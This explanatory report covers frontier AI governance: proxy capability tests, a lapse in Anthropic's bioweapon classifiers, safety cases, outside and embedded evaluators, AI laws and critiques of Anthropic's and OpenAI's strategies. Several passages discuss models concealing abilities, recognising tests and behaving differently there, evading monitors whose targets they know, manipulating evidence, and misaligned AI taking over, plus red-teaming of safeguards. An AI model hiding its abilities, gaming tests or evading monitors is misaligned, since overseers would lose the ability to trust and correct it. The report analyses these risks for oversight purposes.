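Nobody can test this directly, because the test would involve making a weapon, so testers use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that resemble part of the real task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes two approaches. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the abilities that matter most to an attacker and test for them. In a threat simulation, people work through a realistic scenario with appropriate precautions.

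Imagine a trial with 60 volunteers, half with the model and half with only the internet. They attempt a harmless laboratory-planning task that experts regard as comparable to a difficult step. If three people succeed with the internet and twelve with the model, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 40%, and the developer should treat the threshold as crossed. If only four succeed with the model, the developer has learned much less, because a trial of this size could easily miss a real doubling of the success rate.

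A poor score can also mislead in ways that adding volunteers would not fix. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may have better tools than the testers did, or think of an approach that the testers never tried. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that any reassuring result assumes that a system that fails the proxy task also cannot do the dangerous one. If the weapon can be made without the tested step, failing the test proves very little.

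This is why a cautious developer acts once it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards will stop people from misusing what the model can do. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the company's products or by stealing the weights. The evidence comes largely from people who try to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with the outsiders who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers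 for rewards between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all of them combined, and Anthropic believes it met this goal in October.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the release if the argument holds. Otherwise, they can strengthen the classifiers, restrict the model to approved users or hold it back.

#### When the filters were off

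In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that part of this protection had failed for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers had not run on the platforms that contractors used to rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that its policy describes.

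Anthropic later had a model search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The result is fairly reassuring about what happened, but less so about the method that was supposed to prevent misuse. Testers had spent months measuring how hard it was to get past the classifiers, but that kind of test could not reveal that no classifiers were in place for thousands of people.

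### Safety cases and the August 2026 risk report

A developer's argument for a release is a safety case, and a good one is structured so that a critic can examine each part. The main claim is about a system in a particular use, such as "our staff can use this model without a serious risk of catastrophe". Sub-claims, each supported by evidence, are together meant to establish the main claim. A reviewer can reject a case because the evidence is weak, or because the main claim could be false even if every sub-claim were true.

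Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The part on misalignment comes closest to a full safety case. Its top claim is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings is low. In February, Anthropic called this risk very low.

Eight sub-claims support that conclusion. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to conceal strong abilities, and that the misalignment it already knows about would probably do little harm. It judges that severe unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that unnoticed misalignment appearing only in certain situations has a low expected harm. If a model did act badly, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, although Anthropic is less confident of this where the misalignment is both hidden and pervasive. The last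 two sub-claims are that the company has considered the right threats, and that there is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to go wrong, its examination of the processes that produced the current models, and its assessments of how those models behave. None of the four is conclusive, and Anthropic says that two of them make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

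Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if a severely misaligned model had a 30% chance of escaping notice under each of four independent checks, it would escape all four 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). But if one skill, such as recognising tests, got it past every check, it could escape all four 30% of the time.

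The assumption most likely to fail is therefore that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. The search for concealed abilities and the assessment of behaviour both depend on it, and it becomes less reliable as models get better at telling a test from real work. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities or tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. Monitoring offers some protection if test results are misleading, because it covers what a model does in actual use, but it can also fail if the model knows what the monitors look for.

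The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review is useful for catching errors, but it is weak evidence that Claude is trustworthy. Anthropic warns in its policy that as AI systems do more of the analysis, reviewers will have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

#### Outside reviews

A developer's safety case is weak evidence if only the developer has read it. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, under varying conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

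An outside reviewer can reject an argument while agreeing with much of it. Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from automated research was under control, partly based on a survey about how people used its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. METR did not have to show that the models were dangerous, which is how a safety case ought to work.

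But nobody was required to act on that finding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in August that it had not done so.

### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who sees only what the company has written cannot tell what it left out. To address this, Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process as well as finished models.

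Ordinary outside testers get much less access than embedded evaluators. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to run a small number of tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved it. An embedded evaluator could observe the model during development, speak to the engineers who trained it and ask about unreported test results.

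Anthropic has moved quickly to arrange this. On 12 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consulting company, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators.

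In mid-October a team from METR began work at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that SecureBio, which works on biological threats, was also an evaluator, and that Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Other developers may follow. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not by itself entitle evaluators to work inside the companies.

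The first results, in November, showed the value and limits of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

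That reason is a good one, because publishing how to speed up AI progress would defeat the purpose of the exercise. But readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument. The promise of no editorial control was also narrower than it sounded. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the redaction mattered, so the company at least can't redact material in secret.

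#### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. These supervisors work for a public authority, and a bank cannot refuse them. If they find a bank taking dangerous risks, the regulator can order the bank to change its practices.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has none of these advantages. It has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR is not independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules that accountants follow would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

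Gyges is right about authority, since METR can inform the public but cannot stop a training run. METR has shown more independence than its social ties suggest, having publicly rejected one of Anthropic's arguments and disputed one of its judgements. Accenture raises a different concern because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and a shared investment programme worth billions will need careful terms to meet those criteria.

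### Amodei's legislative principles and existing law

Voluntary arrangements end when a company wants them to. Amodei therefore proposes to put them into law, and the first three of the five principles in the November essay would cover most of the stages above:

- Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly.
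- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would have to test frontier models rigorously.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would check that its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.

Amodei's other two principles concern the speed of AI development. He models the whole approach on aviation, where a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. Earlier laws aimed mainly at transparency. Amodei says Anthropic supported such laws in 2025 because the dangers were then too unclear to write good rules about.

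California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

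New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows the same pattern. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets up a state office to oversee them, and permits fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the code of practice sets out one way to meet them. A developer that signs the code must assess risks throughout a model's life and give regulators a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or that it could not find a qualified evaluator. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Regulators can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, and can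 restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

Amodei's first principle would extend duties that already exist, mainly by requiring assessments before training. Mandatory outside testing would be new in the United States and only partly new in Europe. None of these laws requires embedded evaluators.

The American laws require companies to follow frameworks that the companies wrote themselves, a weakness that Amodei's principles would only partly fix. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislators increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold developers to account. But a company that has promised only to keep risk "acceptable" has a legal duty that is almost impossible to breach.

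A federal law could also make matters worse if it replaced stronger state laws. Amodei opposes this and wants federal rules to set a minimum that most state laws can exceed. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they have followed every regulation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Westover's objections

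Some people who want AI development to slow down think this effort is misdirected. On 30 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a critique of what it calls safety-case-based pacing. Under that system, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

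Westover (2026) objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this would come too late, and compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work more slowly than expected. For AI, the brakes include international agreements and security against spies, both of which could take a long time to put in place.

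Deployment is also only one source of danger. Even if a company never deployed a powerful model, a spy could steal the methods for building it. Westover imagines a magic box that always predicts correctly whether a deployment would cause direct harm, and argues that relying on it alone would still be a mistake because it would not account for the theft. A rule that punishes risky deployments could also encourage companies to keep their best models private and to avoid tests in which the models might misbehave. The public would then know less about how far AI had advanced.

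Westover's other main objection is that no such box exists, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A developer can defend a model that is too weak to do harm by pointing to what it fails to do. Once a model is strong enough to do harm, the case has to rest on its alignment and the safeguards around it, which are much harder to establish. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve models worth a great deal of money. Westover expects the auditors to give in, and companies to carry on as dangerously as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Relying on judgement would also make it possible for auditors to favour some companies over others.

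Westover wants to slow development immediately with fixed rules, such as a waiting period before new models can help with AI research, and to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime.

#### How a defender could reply

A defender of safety cases can accept much of the complaint about timing and change the design, since audits can happen before deployment. Amodei's version would require assessments before training and before internal use, and under Anthropic's policy, the argument a developer should make already covers the theft of model weights. Regulators could also demand a full case well before a model reached the dangerous level. These changes would not protect research methods from spies, so separate security rules would still be needed alongside any rule about individual models.

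If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, an honest auditor has to reject every case, because the burden of proof is on the developer. Development then stops until somebody finds a better method. Not knowing how to make a convincing case becomes a problem only if auditors approve weak ones. Westover's forecast is therefore mostly about how people act under pressure. Better institutions could make it less likely to come true by giving auditors secure funding and a legal duty to publish their reasons, and by letting the government block a model without the company's consent.

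Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's principles and agrees that governments should have the power to block models. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on everyone else's behalf.

The defender's reply is weakest when time is short. Auditors cannot become independent, expert and well funded within a few months, and METR's six people at Anthropic are a start on such a system. A fixed waiting period is easier to start with because it needs far less judgement. But someone will eventually have to decide whether to shorten it, extend it or let a particular model through, and will need a reliable way to tell whether a model is safe.

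## The case for building at the frontier with care

If nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerous model is safe, a company that goes on building such models needs some other justification. Anthropic has offered one since 2023. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. How dangerous that AI is will depend on how people build and govern it.
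3. Safety researchers need frontier models to work on, because weaker models do not have the same problems.
4. A leading company can change what its rivals do and help governments write good laws.
5. The benefits of AI are very large.
6. Therefore, a careful company should be at the frontier.

This is an argument about marginal risk, so it can succeed even if Anthropic's own models are not safe by any absolute standard. It also depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would otherwise take its place, an assumption the list leaves out.

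Early in 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% sure powerful AI would arrive within ten years, in the form of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". His forecast assumes that Anthropic and its rivals are all working hard on it, so it gives little indication of how long powerful AI would take without Anthropic, or if governments obstructed it. OpenAI and Google would almost certainly continue if Anthropic closed tomorrow, though perhaps more slowly.

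The large benefits of powerful AI are a good reason to oppose a permanent worldwide ban, but a weak reason for one more company to build it. If other companies will build it anyway, they will also deliver most of the cures and economic growth. Anthropic might bring these benefits sooner, but it would probably bring the dangers sooner too.

### From safety research to influence

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives mainly research reasons for working at the frontier. Some of the worst problems might appear only in models close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that convincing evidence of the danger would come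 only from working with them.

Anthropic was wary of speeding up the field when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. It first used Claude for safety research, then began to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also generally did not publish research that made models more capable.

Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic's caution about speed faded. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built research infrastructure, and quit in about August 2026. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to think it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement. This is one former employee's account, but Amodei has since said openly that he wants Anthropic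 to be at the frontier.

Askell and Carlsmith call Anthropic's position "a calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document the company uses to shape its models' values. They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. They add that sales fund research on frontier models and give the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The bet was succeeding commercially. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025.

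In the September 2026 essay, Amodei described Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way" between building AI too fast, which would be reckless, and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. By November he argued largely from Anthropic's influence, writing that with many organisations able to build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously", and that Anthropic could improve how all of them do it.

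That shift matters because the research argument is now a weaker reason to own a frontier company. METR's staff now study frontier models inside Anthropic without building any of their own. Anthropic could reply that outsiders keep such access only as long as a company allows it, and that they cannot retrain a frontier model differently to see what happens. It also argued in 2023 that somebody has to turn the latest safety research into working systems quickly. These are fair points, but they apply almost as well to a company a few months behind the leader.

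### How the race to the top works

Amodei uses "race to the top" to describe competition that pushes companies towards safer practices. It begins when a company adopts a practice that puts it at a disadvantage, as Anthropic did when it kept its Mythos models from general release for several months. The practice also brings some benefit, such as better recruits or favourable press. Rivals notice that they are missing this benefit and adopt the practice too, which removes the first company's disadvantage. Safety research can spread more simply, because any company can use what another has published.

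Amodei's main example is recruiting. Suppose an engineer has offers from Anthropic and a rival and picks Anthropic because it publishes detailed reports on the risks of its models. Amodei asks every such recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice that attracted the recruits.

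The mechanism is plausible, since companies compete for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want. The method also favours practices that outsiders can see. An extra month of internal testing might improve safety more than a published report would, but few people would choose an employer because of the extra testing.

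Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to make its rivals improve, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also insists that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, thinks Anthropic's actions suggest a strategy very close to that. In CA23's reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and would then use all of its lead time for alignment research before going further.

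### Whether rivals have followed

The best evidence for a race to the top is the spread of if-then safety frameworks. Anthropic announced in March 2023 that it planned to make such commitments and published its policy that September. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

But governments were pushing in the same direction. Most of the frameworks appeared only after the Seoul summit, where companies had promised to write them. Government pressure probably explains the later frameworks better than anything recruits said, although having an example to copy surely helped. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still accepts that the company has probably made some of its competitors' practices safer.

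Embedded evaluators are a more recent test. Amodei points out that after Anthropic committed to them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But the accord does not require signatories to let evaluators work inside their companies, so rivals have only partly followed Anthropic's example.

The agreement among AI leaders in September 2026 on the need to slow down is harder to credit to Anthropic's example. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that the agreement followed a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, and the Hugging Face incident had already shocked OpenAI.

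In some cases rivals have not followed Anthropic's example. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, describes a post in which Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers. Companies can then gain by lacking a safety practice, which is how a race to the bottom works. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that OpenAI was dropping its support for export controls on AI chips while Anthropic still supported them.

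A leading developer can also set a bad example. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed out that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework alongside its main one, with no binding rules on how it uses models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility. Rivals that look to Anthropic for good ideas can also copy this practice, and several developers' policies already refer to what their competitors do.

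#### Influence on the law

Anthropic's influence on legislation is easier to trace, although the company has not always used it to push for stricter rules. Amodei says the company played a key role in passing SB 53, California's transparency law, when AI regulation was very unpopular, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

In October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with several congressional offices. It contained new safety rules but would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft was a legal version of proposals the company had been making for months, and that it left out some of what the company would eventually like to see. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, and argued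 in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company's opening offer shows what compromise it would accept.

Amodei's principles of 30 November are closer to what the critics wanted, since he opposes broad limits on state laws. Being a leading developer gave Anthropic both access to the people who write the rules and a commercial interest in what they wrote.

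### Weighing influence against acceleration

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10% if Anthropic did not exist. The company's influence on its rivals and on the law lowers this to 8%. But its presence also speeds up the race, which leaves less time for safety work and adds three percentage points. The total is 11%, so the world would have been safer without Anthropic. With these made-up numbers, the argument for building at the frontier succeeds only if acceleration adds less than two points.

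The break-even point is the risk without the company multiplied by the share that its influence removes:

| Risk without the company | Share removed by its influence | Acceleration must add less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | One fifth | 2 points |
| 10% | One twentieth | 0.5 points |
| 40% | One fifth | 8 points |
| 40% | One twentieth | 2 points |

A higher starting risk seems to favour Anthropic because a good influence has more danger to remove, but it may remove a smaller share of that danger. If the risk is 40% because alignment is extremely hard, better safeguards and published reports might remove only a twentieth of it, which would bring the company's margin back to two percentage points.

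Nobody knows how much good Anthropic's influence on its rivals does, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Governments, accidents and public opinion also changed what rivals did. The people who now work on safety at Anthropic might otherwise have improved OpenAI or Google from the inside. Even where Anthropic did cause a rival to adopt a safety framework, researchers can't measure how much that changed the chance of a catastrophe.

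The harm from acceleration is just as uncertain. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has sped up the race significantly by pushing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh also thinks it has helped Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). Calvin lists deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before the call to pace the frontier. That may be so, but ordinary business is how a company would accelerate a race. A better defence is that without Anthropic, investors and researchers might have gone to its rivals, and the field would then have moved almost as fast.

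Even a precise figure for the acceleration, such as six months, would not settle how much risk it adds, because that depends on what people would have done with the time. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers used it to advance alignment. If he is right, losing a year should do comparable harm.

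Amodei partly answers this by arguing that an extra year was worth much less in 2023, when studying alignment was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. On this view, whatever Anthropic added to the race in its early years did little harm, because nobody could have used the time well. But the same argument implies that acceleration does the most harm now, when models are worth studying and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

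### What would make Anthropic stop

Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say what would change his mind.

Anthropic's *Core views* describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already largely enough to align advanced AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence of this and warn the world. In a scenario close to the pessimistic one, Anthropic might help direct the world's effort into safety research while AI progress halted.

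Anthropic named the failure of its own safety techniques as one sign of the pessimistic scenario. For example, methods that work on one generation of models might break down on the next, or a model that passed every check might turn out to have been hiding its goals. The Hugging Face incident was a mild example, since OpenAI's training had worked in some respects and failed in others. Amodei took it as a reason to slow down and work harder. That is a sensible response to one failure, but a company could respond the same way to the tenth, because the next method might always work and no failure proves that safe AI is impossible.

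The evidence could also come too late. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI existed. It therefore promised to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. The 2026 stopping condition reverses the burden of proof, since Anthropic continues unless it comes to believe that safety is impossible.

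Safe AI could be possible but take too long to develop. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a post by a critic of the company, recounts a conversation about this with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. The critic saw a 15% chance that aligning superintelligence would require a pause of ten years or more, while Hatfield-Dodds put it at about 5%. They agreed that much of their disagreement came from this difference, and the critic admitted that at 5% it would be hard to weigh this danger against that of catastrophic misuse. But neither estimate would make Anthropic stop if the condition for stopping requires a belief that safe AI is impossible. Someone who was sure that alignment needed another decade could still call it possible, even if rivals would finish building superintelligence in three years.

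A more useful condition would be a test set in advance. For example, one team could secretly give some models harmful goals, and a second team could try to identify them. Anthropic could promise to stop training more capable models if the second team missed more than a set number, and to resume once it did better. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise. Now, the decision depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and they have a lot to lose by changing their minds.

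### Whether Anthropic's care is enough

Mowshowitz grants that developers' choices matter and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that the safety practices Anthropic calls the top are "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In this view, Anthropic's attempt to lead draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices. If those practices will still be inadequate when superintelligence arrives, improving them does not justify speeding up its arrival.

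A defender can reply that strong safety practices often begin as weak ones. A company that already admits outside evaluators can give them more power later, which is easier than starting with none. This works only if the practices improve faster than the models do, and Amodei's reason for wanting to slow down is that they have not.

Mowshowitz also argues that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. But after the White House accord, Anthropic said publicly that "you can't do safety from second place", one of several statements that Amodei later agreed it could have handled better. The recruiting example supports Mowshowitz. To win an engineer away from OpenAI, Anthropic has to be an attractive employer with a good reputation, but it does not need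 the best model in the world that month. The case for leading depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling a few months behind, which nobody has measured.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, thinks Amodei understates the danger. In a reply to an essay Amodei published earlier in 2026, Greenblatt put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and spent it on building more carefully, Greenblatt would still expect a risk of perhaps 20%. Greenblatt thinks a lead of two or three years, used well, would lower the risk substantially, but does not expect anyone to have one. CA23 expresses doubt that Anthropic will have even a month to spare.

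Greenblatt argues that Amodei relies too much on how current models behave. If AI takes over AI research, many years of progress could happen in one year, and the resulting systems might differ so much from today's that present evidence about alignment would hardly apply. People could not correct such systems by watching them, because even a long investigation might not reveal what an action was for. AI could also speed up safety research, which Greenblatt sees as the main hope, but an unreliable one.

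Amodei could answer that his case does not require the total risk to be low, since a careful company can still be an improvement when the danger is high. He has also moved towards Greenblatt's position by asking for an extra year or two. But if Greenblatt is anywhere near right, Anthropic is careful only compared with its rivals, because he expects a one-in-five chance of disaster even if things go fairly well for the company.

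Zarkesh argues that Anthropic needs to believe its competitors are worse, because the better they look, the harder it is to justify racing them on safety grounds. That gives the company and its staff a reason to stay pessimistic about OpenAI in particular, and Zarkesh noticed the full extent of this bias only after leaving. There may still be a real difference between the companies, as CA23 considers Anthropic's models obviously better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use. But if the race to the top works, that difference should shrink, which would weaken the case for Anthropic to stay ahead.

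Nate Soares, a critic of the whole enterprise who posts as So8res (2026), accepts in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that it is unclear what people should do if they cannot stop the race but think they can run it more safely. But he is sure that anyone who takes on building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Eleven days after that post, Amodei proposed federal speed limits on AI development and delayed Anthropic's next model. Both actions partly answer Soares's objection, although Amodei still rejects the pause that would change the circumstances most.

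### Carlsmith on restraint and working at Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move from a large grant-making foundation to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Four months later, again writing in a personal capacity, Carlsmith argued that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be holding AI development back quite a lot, even though this would delay the benefits. Carlsmith wrote that people who reject restraint in every case are in effect planning to die in any scenario where survival depends on restraint.

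Carlsmith does not conclude that slowing down is always right, because it could concentrate power in a few hands or give ground to authoritarian governments, and it would be hard to enforce between countries that distrust each other. Carlsmith is more confident that people should at least "build the brakes", that is, create the option of slowing down in case the evidence of danger gets stronger.

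Someone can therefore work at Anthropic while believing that the field is moving too fast. The justification is the company's own on a smaller scale, that somebody will do the job and it had better be someone who worries about the consequences. It also has the same weakness, because a talented employee helps the company move faster. Even safety work can have this effect. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that people often argued about whether training models on human feedback was really safety research, since it also made the models more valuable as products. Anthropic held that it was safety research and that later safety methods had depended on it.

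## The case for continuing under limits that rivals share

OpenAI also intends to keep building, but it relies less than Anthropic on setting a good example. It wants all the leading developers to accept the same limits, so that none falls behind by being careful. The idea goes back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for coordination among developers and an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI also wanted people around the world to decide democratically what the most powerful systems may do, but admitted it did not know how to arrange this.

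### Gradual release

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman argued for releasing AI in steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Altman expected practice to differ from theory and wanted to avoid having only one chance to get it right. If companies release weaker systems first, people and governments have time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules. Developers can also find faults while those faults do less harm. He added that the leading developers might eventually have to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models.

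ChatGPT's release fits this argument well, because users quickly found faults that OpenAI's testers had missed, while the model was too weak to do much harm. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Pachocki compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, traffic laws and crash tests.

But people can learn only from the models they get to use, and developers now have better ones. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures OpenAI published in November show a clear gap between the public GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. Axios reported the same month that some employees consider certain models too powerful ever to release, according to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026).

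Faster progress makes this problem worse. Suppose a company's staff use each new model for six months before the public gets it. If AI progress doubles in speed, the model the public is learning from will be twice as far behind the one the staff are using.

The stakes are also no longer low. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI could test Astra and add safeguards before releasing it, but a serious fault found after release could do serious damage. Slow release also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

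Gradual release is still useful. A school or a bank can't prepare for AI that it has never seen, and millions of users will find faults that testers miss. A developer could also apply the idea internally by giving a new model more freedom only as it proves reliable. But neither practice limits how capable the internal models become.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

OpenAI proposed such a limit on 30 November. In the statement, Altman and Brockman first explain why they consider building smarter AI "imperative". They say AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and making new businesses possible, and that it also strengthens national security, including defence against cyberattacks.

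Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition in AI drives progress, gives people a choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But OpenAI also wants to preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its own future, which companies and countries do not automatically protect when they compete.

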